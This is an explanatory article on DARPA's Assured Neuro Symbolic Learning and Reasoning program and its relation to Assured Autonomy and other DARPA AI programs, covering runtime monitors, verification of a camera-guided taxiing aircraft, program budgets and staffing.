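# How DARPA's ANSR Program Relates to Assured Autonomy and Other DARPA AI Programs

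## DARPA's AI programs and the two initiatives around them

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the United States Department of Defense agency that funds high-risk research, mostly at companies and universities. In June 2022 it announced Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a program to build autonomous systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit rules, logic or equations. DARPA hoped these systems would give people better grounds for trust than neural networks alone. Five years earlier it had launched Assured Autonomy, where researchers looked for such grounds mainly by verifying and monitoring the learned parts of aircraft and other vehicles. DARPA presented ANSR as an answer to problems that Assured Autonomy had left, so it is natural to call ANSR its successor, but how accurate that is depends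 partly on how DARPA starts, staffs and ends its programs, and on what else it was funding.

DARPA's Explainable AI program dealt with systems that can give reasons for their outputs. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) dealt with inputs that an attacker has crafted to fool a model, and Competency-Aware Machine Learning with systems that can judge how well they will do a task. The newest of these programs, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), dates from 2026 and, like ANSR, joins learning to logic. The two wider initiatives around these programs are AI Next (2018) and AI Forward (2023).

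### How a DARPA program works

DARPA has six technical offices, which organize their work into programs. Each program is a fixed-term project under one program manager. Matt Turek, then deputy director of the Information Innovation Office, said in a public interview with CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), that "everyone is on a clock at DARPA". Managers leave after a limited term, and ideas for programs come from the bottom up.

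DARPA usually starts a program by publishing a broad agency announcement, which describes the problem and invites proposals. Fisher's *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World* (2025) distinguishes single-program announcements from office-wide ones, which cover an office's general scope and stay open for a year or two. A program's announcement divides the work into technical areas, which teams bid on, and phases, each with its own targets. DARPA calls the winning teams performers.

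CLARA follows the pattern, although DARPA solicited it under a different label, a "Disruption Opportunity". *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) describes two technical areas. Teams in the first develop ways to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, while the second produces a software library that joins all their tools. Phase 1 lasts fifteen months and phase 2 lasts nine, with milestones every quarter. A team must combine at least two kinds of component in phase 1 and at least three in phase 2. A separate evaluation group sets the test problems.

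When a program ends, other organizations have to take up its results. Turek described two routes, one through the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and one through companies that turn the research into products. Neither route provides for a successor program. A later manager may take up the same problem, but with a new announcement and new targets.

Programs also change managers midway. Sandeep Neema was the manager of both Assured Autonomy and ANSR when DARPA (2017, 2022) announced them. Less than six months after the ANSR announcement, DARPA (2022) introduced Alvaro Velasquez as the manager who had taken over ANSR. The shared founding manager links the two programs, but someone else ran ANSR for nearly all of its life.

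### Assurance, and why testing is not enough

Assurance is confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave safely and as intended. Engineers have traditionally gained it by following strict safety standards during design and then testing the result. The DARPA program's home page, *Assured Autonomy*, explains why this approach fails for machines that learn. The standards mostly assume a human operator in the loop, and they assume that a system stops changing once it is in service.

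Testers could count accidents instead of using the standards, but they would need a very large number of trials. A self-driving vehicle is arguably safe enough if it crashes no more often per mile than a human driver does. If a failure has probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this drops below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. A tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million trials. Strictly speaking, the count starts again if the neural network is retrained. DARPA also said in 2017 that this approach would require millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades.

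Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA judged that it offered very little confidence about rare events with grave consequences, where confidence matters most. A simulator contains only the hazards its builders thought to include. Real trials have a milder form of the same weakness, since they sample only the conditions on the test days and the machine may later work in others. An engineer can read a conventional program's code and reason about cases nobody tried, but a trained network is a very large set of numbers that can't be read that way.

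In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*, Turek compared the state of AI engineering to building a bridge, driving trucks over it to see whether it falls down, and rebuilding it until it stops falling. Real bridge engineers, he said, know what load a beam will carry before they install it. Assurance research is largely a search for an equivalent calculation for AI. It supplements testing. Assured Autonomy's teams, for example, tested a small aircraft by having it taxi around obstacles.

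DARPA has used "assurance" in somewhat different senses. For Assured Autonomy, it covered a system's "safety and functional correctness", first at design time and then continually in operation. Grosof defines it for CLARA as verifiability with strong explainability, through automated proofs. A system can meet the second definition without meeting the first, because a proof that a decision follows from the rules does not prevent a collision if a camera has misread the scene or somebody wrote a bad rule.

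### The three waves of AI

DARPA bases its case for combining rules with learning on a history of AI in three waves. John Launchbury, a former director of the Information Innovation Office, presented this history in 2017, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). DARPA (2018) used it to launch AI Next.

The first wave, from the 1960s, was handcrafted knowledge, in which experts wrote rules for computers to apply. DARPA's example is tax preparation software. These systems are predictable within their domain but fail easily outside it, and their rules are slow and expensive to write. The second wave, from the 1990s, was statistical learning, in which systems such as deep neural networks extract patterns from large amounts of data. In 2018, DARPA complained that these systems needed a lot of good data, did not adapt when conditions changed, came with few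 performance guarantees and could not explain their results.

DARPA wanted to bring about the third wave, which it called "contextual adaptation", meaning machines that recognize a new situation and reason about what to do in it. This description doesn't specify a method, so in principle a purely statistical system could meet it. In March 2023, Turek described third-wave AI more specifically, as combining the rules-based and statistical approaches. The idea is that each wave's strength covers the other's weakness. DARPA gave the same reasoning when it announced ANSR, saying that symbolic systems lend themselves to assurance but cope badly with real-world uncertainty, which learning handles well.

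A program that combines rules and learning fits the third wave because DARPA is betting that the combination will produce the ability. Forecast International rightly treats this as ANSR's hypothesis. In the same 2023 interview, Turek said he had not yet seen a successful example of third-wave AI, and he placed ChatGPT in the second wave. He was judging the language models of early 2023, so his assessment should not be applied to those of 2026.

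### AI Next

DARPA's director, Steven Walker, unveiled AI Next on September 7, 2018, at the agency's sixtieth-anniversary symposium. It was a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in "new and existing programs". Much of AI Next was a common name for work already under way. At the launch, DARPA counted more than 20 programs advancing the state of the art in AI and over 60 that applied AI in some way. A later DARPA page, *AI Next*, describes the portfolio as "some 50" programs.

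There was also new money, some of which appears in DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). Funding for one applied-research project, Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, rose from $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 to $96.9 million in 2019. DARPA requested $161.2 million for 2020 and attributed that increase to new AI programs.

DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, the fuller of its two pages on the initiative, sets out five areas, of which three bear on assurance:

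- **Robust AI** starts from the admission that "the failure modes of AI technologies are poorly understood", and covers analytic and experimental work to understand them.
- **Adversarial AI** is about attack: changed inputs that would never fool a person, corrupted training data, and ordinary hacking of the software.
- **Next generation AI** takes in systems that explain their actions and that acquire and use common-sense knowledge.

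The other two areas were new capabilities, such as automated software accreditation, and cheaper, more power-efficient computing. AI Explorations were also central to the campaign. These are small projects that give researchers 18 months to find out whether an idea is feasible, and DARPA aims to start them within three months of announcing the opportunity. DARPA now marks AI Next as complete.

### AI Forward

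DARPA introduced AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI, in early 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, though according to Turek the agency had conceived the initiative before then. Unlike AI Next, which was built around a portfolio of programs, AI Forward centered on two workshops.

The first workshop took place online in June 2023 and the second in Boston that summer, each with about 100 participants from companies, universities and government. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, then director of the Information Innovation Office, recalled that they began with "probably 800 or so crazy ideas" on sticky notes and cut them to 35, which participants wrote up as three-page papers. The most popular themes were aligning AI with human intentions, describing social norms and values, and defending against the weaponization of values. Some of the ideas, such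 as AI systems that can reason about their own strengths and weaknesses, were close to the older programs.

DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* names three research thrusts. Foundational theory would establish what AI systems can do and what their limits are. AI engineering would make it possible to build systems that work predictably outside the laboratory, and human-AI teaming would make those systems good partners for people of varied backgrounds. The papers contributed to a new round of AI Explorations. Fisher expected three of these, one more than planned. DARPA also gave the material to its program managers as a source of ideas for full programs.

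AI Forward's workshops and 18-month studies cost little compared with a $2 billion campaign, and the initiative is better understood as a way to choose research than as a body of research. A similar, more recent DARPA initiative is AI Forge, which the agency now lists as SI Forge. DARPA (2026) describes it as a way to involve frontier AI companies in the security and reliability research that national security needs.

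### Where the six programs fall

The end of a DARPA program is often less well documented than its start. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that Assured Autonomy finished its 18-month first phase shortly before January 2020 and that a second phase would follow. In May 2022, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, still listed William Martin as project lead. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) described GARD as a new program, and DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) lists Bruce Draper as its lead. By March 2024, DARPA had passed some of GARD's defenses to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

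DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the selection of ANSR's teams in September 2023. Forecast International, citing DARPA's budget book, listed the program's funding as $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. It attributed the 2026 drop partly to a change in bookkeeping and partly to ANSR probably nearing completion. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) dates the CLARA solicitation to February 10, 2026, and an amendment, DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), moved the planned start to June 22.

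| Program | Start | End or latest known status | Office | Program managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Solicited 2016, began 2017 | Ended 2021 | Information Innovation Office | David Gunning, later Matt Turek |
| Assured Autonomy | Announced August 2017 | Still listed in May 2022; end date unconfirmed | Information Innovation Office | Sandeep Neema; William Martin by May 2022 |
| GARD | New program in January 2019 | Defenses handed over by March 2024; end date unconfirmed | Information Innovation Office | Bruce Draper by May 2022 |
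| Competency-Aware Machine Learning | 2019 | End date unconfirmed | Defense Sciences Office | Jiangying Zhou |
| ANSR | Announced June 2022 | Funded into fiscal 2026; probably near its end | Information Innovation Office | Sandeep Neema; Alvaro Velasquez by November 2022 |
| CLARA | Solicited February 2026 | Planned start June 2026, for 24 months | Defense Sciences Office | Benjamin Grosof |

The entries for Explainable AI and Competency-Aware Machine Learning, and the office listed for Assured Autonomy, are less certain than the rest because they are based on what is commonly reported, not on a DARPA document. In May 2026, DARPA renamed the Information Innovation Office the Information Processing Techniques Office, restoring its earlier name (DARPA, 2026).

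DARPA names none of the six programs in its launch announcement for AI Next, its two pages about that campaign, or its accounts of AI Forward. Any claim that a program belonged to either initiative is therefore an inference, and some of these inferences are much stronger than others. The strongest is for GARD, because DARPA's description of the adversarial AI area matches its problem almost exactly, and the program appeared four months after DARPA had promised several new announcements within a year. Explainable AI also fits well, since DARPA used "explainability" as an example of next-generation work. Assured Autonomy and Competency-Aware Machine Learning match the robust AI area by subject, but Assured Autonomy was more than a year old when AI Next began, so the campaign can at most have adopted it.

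It is less clear whether ANSR belonged to either initiative. AI Next was probably still running in June 2022, because DARPA's page for it links to an AI Explorations announcement numbered from that year. ANSR's later budget line also has the same name, Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis, as the project that grew so quickly after 2018. This evidence makes it only plausible that ANSR was a late member of AI Next. AI Forward cannot have shaped ANSR's original design, since ANSR's solicitation came out a year before the first AI Forward workshop. Both are concerned with trustworthy AI, though, and DARPA's page on AI Forward includes "hybrid methods", the agency's usual term for work like ANSR's, among the techniques it was already funding.

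## How Assured Autonomy tried to make learning systems safe

Assured Autonomy aimed for "continual assurance", which DARPA defined as making a provisional case for a system's safety at design time, then monitoring, updating and re-evaluating that case while the system was in use. The program dealt with cyber-physical systems, machines such as drones and cars in which software senses and controls physical processes. Each had at least one learning-enabled component, a part whose behavior comes from training. DARPA defined these components broadly so that the same tools would work for image classifiers, learned control policies and learned models of how a vehicle moves.

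Engineers already used assurance cases, structured arguments that link claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them. In a briefing for bidders in August 2017, DARPA used a car's brakes to illustrate the limits of these arguments. Engineers could assure a brake pedal that works by electronic signal, but not an automatic collision-avoidance braking system that uses a neural network to interpret camera images.

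### Conditional evidence and how the parts fit together

DARPA's solution was to accept weaker evidence, which it called conditional evidence, and monitor whether it still applied. Suppose an analysis shows that a network locates a runway's centerline to within half a meter as long as the images resemble its training data. That result is useful on a clear day but may not apply in fog, so the aircraft needs a way to detect fog.

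Teams began with design tools. They used formal verification to prove mathematically that a model of a system satisfied a stated property, and ran simulations meant to provoke behavior the designers had not expected. DARPA also wanted tools that would automatically generate runtime monitors to check whether a proof's assumptions held while the vehicle was running.

A runtime monitor is software that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when inputs or behavior leave the expected range. Some monitors would enforce hard safety limits, and others would check for differences between the training data and current sensor data. An alarm triggers a fallback, a simpler and safer behavior such as stopping.

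The monitors' findings would also feed into a dynamic assurance case, in which software recalculates confidence in the safety argument as the evidence changes. Separate teams supplied the vehicles, simulators and test problems. DARPA did not let them also develop the assurance methods, so no team tested its own methods on problems it had set.

The program funded safety-aware learning, which builds safety into training, as well as methods for checking finished networks. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a plan by the software company and four universities to train neural networks to be provably correct. Another example is Revel, listed in the program's public software catalog, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Revel uses a "shield" to limit what a learner can do and updates the shield during training, so that the learner stays safe even while it is still making mistakes.

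### The targets of 2017

The 2017 briefing planned three phases over four years and gave a table of targets:

| Measure | Before the program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Computing overhead of monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
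| Items of conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

Dimensions here are the variables needed to describe the system's state, such as position, speed and heading. Under the last row, the number of physical trials would have fallen to between 10 and 100.

These were fairly loose targets. DARPA labeled the table as an illustration and asked bidders to propose their own metrics. Neither DARPA's 2020 account of phase 1 nor Turek's 2024 summary of the program gives results against the targets in the table. The teams reported results in their own papers and talks, but mostly on other metrics.

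### A taxiing aircraft that steers by camera

The best-documented test problem is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline (the cross-track error) and its heading error. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions in which TaxiNet failed. Their tool, VerifAI, varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position in a flight simulator. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Because the researchers let the aircraft begin as far as 8 meters away, they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters and required it to stay there for the rest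 of the 30-second run. The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 percent.

The failures had identifiable causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed its own and hid the markings. TaxiNet also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow came into view after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem went away. They then reran the failed cases, giving the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. The aircraft succeeded every time, which showed that the network's estimates had caused the failures.

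Retraining on a new set of the same size but with more varied conditions raised the success rate to 82 percent. A set that also overrepresented the intersection raised it to 86 percent, and only 0.5 percent of runs left the runway. But adding intersection images to the first new set and training further cut the success rate from 82 to 73 percent. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14 percent failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they noted that TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for deployment.

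Runtime monitors are meant to catch the failures that remain. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how a team led by Collins Aerospace added them to the taxiing aircraft. Three monitors estimated the cross-track error without using the network:

- The preferred monitor tracked the aircraft's position by adding up its GPS velocity over time.
- If GPS was missing or less accurate, a second monitor found the centerline with conventional edge detection.
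- If both failed, a third worked from the aircraft's measured accelerations.

A contingency manager then chose a normal, slow or halt command based on where the aircraft was and where it would end up if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some needless stops on the runway. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

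To test all this, the team deliberately took a badly trained network, which had seen only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. They also ran a network trained only on afternoon images at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs without a failure rate, so they show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

The team's tools used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the software that chose among the monitors, with a proof of correctness that covered the switching but not the network. Cofer also asked whether monitors and fallbacks can be simpler to verify than the network they guard. For taxiing they can, since GPS gives roughly the same information as the network, but there is no equivalent of GPS for recognizing a person on the runway.

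### Measuring what a network does not know

For problems like that, a monitor has to judge whether the network's input resembles its training data. Koutsoukos explains in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* how a Vanderbilt University team did this. For each new image, the monitor generates several reconstructions and measures how far each lies from the center of the region where the training images cluster. It compares each distance with the distances for a separate set of calibration images. The share of calibration images that are at least as far out is the reconstruction's *p*-value, so a small *p*-value means that the image looks unlike the training images.

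One small *p*-value could be chance. The monitor therefore combines all *N* of them into a single score:

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε *p*ₖ^(ε−1) dε

*M* averages 1 for familiar images, whose *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Several small *p*-values together make *M* very large, and the monitor raises an alarm when the logarithm of *M* passes a threshold.

The team tested the method on Boeing's airport images. It trained the monitor on 23,403 pictures of aircraft and ground vehicles, then tested it on 3,249 pictures of the same kinds of object and 1,135 pictures of people, a category absent from its training data. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of detection, was about 0.85, which means the monitor gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one about 85 percent of the time. This is well above chance, but not good enough for the monitor to be the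 only safeguard for a person on a runway.

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) quantified uncertainty about the taxiing aircraft for its assurance case by estimating the probability that its true cross-track error was under 2 meters. Their statistical model divided the runway's width into nine intervals and estimated the probability that the aircraft was in each, using the camera image, the network's estimates, an alarm for unusual images and the aircraft's previous position. They then added the probabilities for the seven intervals within 2 meters of the centerline. Running the model a few steps ahead gave a forecast.

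The model was designed to spread its estimate evenly when inputs were unlike its training data. If that means equal weight on all nine intervals, the aircraft would still get a score of 7/9, or 78 percent, on those inputs, so an alarm threshold would have to be well above that. The model was also trained on different samples from the same simulated environments as the network, so it might fail in some of the same situations.

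This was the computable part of a dynamic assurance case. Asaadi and colleagues thought that a number like this could change during a mission, but that the written argument, meant to convince people, should change only between missions. They left the dynamic updating to future work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) returned to it with a framework for revising an aircraft's risk assessment from measurements in operation. Denney and Pai still described the framework as a basis for implementation in their assurance-case tool, AdvoCATE, so this part of the program's original idea seems to have matured slowest.

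*I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), by outside researchers, makes the related criticism that methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases usually work at design time but not in operation, where missing evidence can undermine the original estimate and lead to fatal accidents. The taxiing model partly addresses this because it can, in principle, recalculate as new images arrive, but it covers only one property of one system.

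### Tests on real vehicles

The program also tested its methods on real vehicles. In the taxiing tests that DARPA reported in January 2020, Boeing's small aircraft steered around an obstacle, and when its camera feed became noisy or obscured, it stopped until it could safely continue. HRL Laboratories put a learned obstacle detector with verified mathematical properties on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, which had to follow a planned path around obstacles. An underwater vehicle developed with Northrop Grumman inspected structures on the seafloor without a map and completed in one mission what would typically take several. DARPA gave no failure rates for any of these tests. Neema, the program manager, said that important work remained before real-world use, including covering more hazards and making the systems robust to changes in the environment.

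A later test problem was avoiding other aircraft in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional backup each propose an escape route. Monitoring software predicts the paths of both aircraft and chooses a route that keeps them apart. Turek was probably referring to this work when he told CSIS in 2024 that the program had integrated an avoidance system into a real aircraft and tested it. He saw the achievement as the ability to make assured statements about certain classes of machine learning algorithm.

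Cofer and colleagues found a flaw in the avoidance network through formal verification, using Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. The network always turned away, as it should, when the other aircraft was flying in the same direction and dangerously close, at under 2,750 meters. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The result shows what such analysis can add to testing and why the system needed a backup.

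### What became of the tools

DARPA had promised a set of public tools, and it delivered them. Besides VerifAI, Marabou, AdvoCATE and Revel, they include:

- **NNV**, for verifying neural networks and the systems they control.
- **ALC Design Studio**, for designing, training and testing systems with learned components.
- **Copilot**, a language for writing runtime monitors, which Galois created with NASA.

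Work on some of these tools has continued since the program ended. NNV's code last changed on January 22, 2026, according to ecosyste.ms' *Neural Network Verification Software Tool*. NASA's undated *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* lists continued work on AdvoCATE, including extending it to safety cases used during operation. The catalog has not been kept up as well. In June 2026, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Call for Papers* still advertised a 2024 conference, above long stretches of placeholder text. Boeing has also continued to work on automated taxiing. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports demonstrations on a Cessna Caravan in a project with Europe's aviation regulator.

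### The limits of formal methods

The main technical objection to the program's approach concerns scale. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) credits the program with advancing both formal methods and runtime monitoring. But formal methods search a system's possible states exhaustively, and every added variable multiplies the number of states. The paper also argues that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers work out how such methods fit into ordinary systems engineering.

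Cameras make this worse, because every pixel is an input. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes the team's goal of verifying networks as large as VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, in under an hour. Such a proof shows that the answer stays right when a given image changes by a bounded amount. It doesn't cover every image a camera could capture of a runway, and even defining the correct answer for all of those images is hard.

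One approach is to verify a simplified version of the system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces TaxiNet's continuous estimates with a small number of discrete positions and models the whole aircraft as a chain of probabilistic steps. This makes the analysis tractable, but the result is only as reliable as the model of the camera and network. Real light, weather and lens faults vary more than any finite set of images can show.

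The other response is to rely on the monitors without verifying the network itself. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until researchers can prove enough about neural networks. Its example is an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. However, that system contains no neural network, and detecting that an aircraft is about to hit the ground is much easier than detecting that a vision network has misread a scene.

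Cofer, who had spent years on the program, came to a similar view by May 2023. He thought engineers could already make a convincing case for small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives for safety-critical use. He noted that machine learning is strongest in perception, which is also where it is hardest to verify.

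## What ANSR kept from Assured Autonomy and what it changed

Assured Autonomy was still running when DARPA solicited proposals for ANSR on June 1, 2022. The solicitation, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), credits the older program with tools that verify a system's behavior, monitors and recovery strategies for learned components, and a framework for assurance cases. It then describes two problems these tools had not solved.

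### Defects that stay and fallbacks that spoil the mission

Verification and simulation had made it quicker to find a network's defects. In a conventional program, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and change it, but engineers could repair a network only by retraining it, which might not remove the defect or help the network cope with new situations. The taxiing aircraft's network improved a great deal when it was retrained on more varied images, but a further round aimed at one known defect made it worse.

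The other problem is that frequent fallbacks may keep a vehicle safe but stop it from finishing its job. In a hypothetical ten-minute drone flight, a monitor that checks the drone's network once a second makes 600 checks. If each check independently has a probability *q* of triggering a fallback, the chance of at least one during the flight is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁶⁰⁰. That chance is about 45 percent when *q* is 0.1 percent, and about 6 percent when *q* is 0.01 percent.

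Real alarms are not independent, since a patch of fog would set off many in a row. At the same average rate, fewer flights would then have any fallbacks, but those that did would have several. Engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real dangers. Otherwise they need a component that goes wrong less often, and DARPA wanted ANSR to produce one.

### Alternating between a network and a search for rules

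DARPA's hypothesis was that many of machine learning's weaknesses have two causes. Networks cannot make use of background knowledge, and they treat each data set as unrelated to the others, although real observations often share an underlying cause. The solicitation sketches a training procedure meant to deal with both:

1. The network adjusts its weights to fit the data, as in ordinary training.
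2. A search looks for a combination of building blocks from the domain, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data.
3. The system combines the two representations and measures how well they do together.
4. The cycle repeats until the symbolic part stops changing and the combination scores as well as it can.

Suppose a drone is tracking cars. The network learns to estimate each car's position from camera images, and the search finds that a simple equation for steady motion along a road fits most of the tracks. If a tree then hides one car for two seconds, the network alone might lose the car or place it inside a house. A hybrid system would go back and forth between the image and the equation until it found a position consistent with both.

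The symbolic part should also make assurance easier, because engineers can use established tools to check rules and equations against a specification. However, these checks do not cover the learned step from pixels to symbols.

DARPA offered the procedure as an example and left teams free to propose others. It cited two early results as grounds for confidence. In the first, from 2020, a learning system called Revel expressed its policies as small programs that people could read and verify, and it avoided crashes in an environment it had not seen before. Revel is also in Assured Autonomy's tool catalog, so ANSR drew some of its inspiration from work connected to the older program. In the second, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of objects' positions and orientations, with accuracy 30 to 40 percent above the baseline in several cases.

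DARPA set three conditions for calling a system trustworthy. It must be robust to perturbations, whether suggested by domain knowledge or chosen by an adversary. It needs an assurance framework that creates and analyzes varied evidence about safety and risk. It must also be predictable with respect to a specification and models of "fitness". Assured Autonomy's tools mostly served the second and third conditions. They could do less for robustness, since monitoring a network does not make it less fragile.

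### How the work, the missions and the targets changed

| | Assured Autonomy | ANSR |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance methods | Three areas: design-time verification, monitoring in operation, dynamic assurance cases | One area for specification and assurance |
| New AI algorithms | Some safety-aware learning | An area of their own |
| Platforms and test problems | One area | One area |
| Adversarial evaluation | No separate area | An area of its own |
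| Test missions | Taxiing, driving around obstacles, inspecting the seafloor, avoiding other aircraft | Reconnaissance over a dense city |
| Planned length | Four years, with an 18-month first phase | Four years, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months |
| Main targets | Size of system that tools can verify, monitor overhead, number of physical trials | Tenfold improvement over baselines, under 5% loss when the scene changes |

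ANSR's single assurance area kept much of Assured Autonomy's approach. DARPA expected that nobody could analyze everything a hybrid system might do, so it asked teams to map an "assured region", where they could prove the system met its specification, and to estimate the risk outside it. This resembles Assured Autonomy's conditional evidence, which is valid only while certain assumptions hold. DARPA also listed dynamic assurance cases and runtime risk assessment among the methods bidders might use.

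ANSR made a more consequential change by letting one team bid both to build an algorithm and to supply the evidence that it was safe. In Assured Autonomy, DARPA had kept the assurance developers apart from the people who set their test problems. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, ANSR's evaluator, provides the independent check by acting as a red team and trying to disprove the other teams' assurance claims.

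The missions differ in what counts as success. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017) gives unmanned aircraft sharing controlled airspace with passenger planes as an example application of Assured Autonomy. Safety is the main problem there, and stopping or turning away is often acceptable. In ANSR's mission, a soldier only marks an area on a map. The drone has to explore it without help, work out who is friendly, hostile or neutral, and build a common operating picture, a shared and continually updated account of the scene, which it can't do if it keeps retreating to safety. DARPA also planned for the drone to carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, whose use a human would control.

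In phase 1, teams could work on parts of the mission separately, for example by planning a drone's route while assuming its perception was perfect. Phase 2 would combine the parts in simulation, and phase 3 would end with live exercises at military sites.

The tenfold target makes sense for errors or for a measure such as the time a mission takes. It cannot refer to accuracy, because DARPA put the baseline for recognizing objects in video at 60 percent, which could not even double. A tenfold cut in errors would take them from 40 percent to 4. The 5 percent target is clearer. Evaluators would change the types of people and vehicles in a scene, or how they moved, and performance should drop by less than 5 percent. Both targets apply to the autonomous system, whereas most of the 2017 targets applied to the tools for checking such a system.

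### Who carried the work over

Sandeep Neema was the founding manager of both programs. Alvaro Velasquez soon took over ANSR from him and seems to have kept to his plan. When DARPA announced the teams in September 2023, Velasquez defined trust in the solicitation's words, as confidence in a system's "ability to perform an underspecified task", and the program still had three phases ending in a live exercise. Velasquez also did research in the field. He co-wrote *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023), a survey that described the approach as still at a primitive stage.

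Assurance work in ANSR went largely to people who had already done such work for DARPA. Four organizations have both algorithm and assurance roles in ANSR: Vanderbilt University, Collins Aerospace, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley. Vanderbilt and Collins had led teams in Assured Autonomy. Berkeley researchers helped create VerifAI, one of that program's tools, so Berkeley probably had an Assured Autonomy award too. Whether SRI had one is unconfirmed. The other ANSR algorithm teams are at the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Central Florida, Monash University and Carnegie Mellon University.

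Particular methods are harder to trace from one program to the other. One good candidate is Scenic, a Berkeley language for describing scenes. Fremont and colleagues had used it with VerifAI to generate conditions for the taxiing aircraft. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to use it in ANSR's simulator to create scenarios automatically and make training conditions more varied. Scenic would then help train systems as well as expose their failures.

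### Budget and status

Forecast International's budget figures, taken from DARPA's 2025 budget book, total $46.6 million for fiscal 2023 through 2026. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* puts SRI's share at $5.4 million.

DARPA told bidders to assume a start on January 5, 2023, so phase 1 would have ended in July 2024 and the program in January 2027. But in September 2024 Keno and colleagues still described phase 2 as future work, so ANSR probably started late. On that schedule it would be in its last phase in late 2026. The $4 million listed for fiscal 2026 looks small for a year of live exercises, even allowing for the change in bookkeeping. Whether the live exercise has taken place is unconfirmed.

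### Searching a simulated suburb

Systems & Technology Research and Microsoft built the simulator that the teams share. For an interim phase 1 evaluation, Keno and colleagues generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighborhood, with snow, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. A drone receives sensor data and symbolic information, such as the boundaries of no-fly zones, the probability that a target is in each part of the map, or that a certain car has a garage to its right. A system has to combine the sensor data with the symbolic information to tell one red sedan from another.

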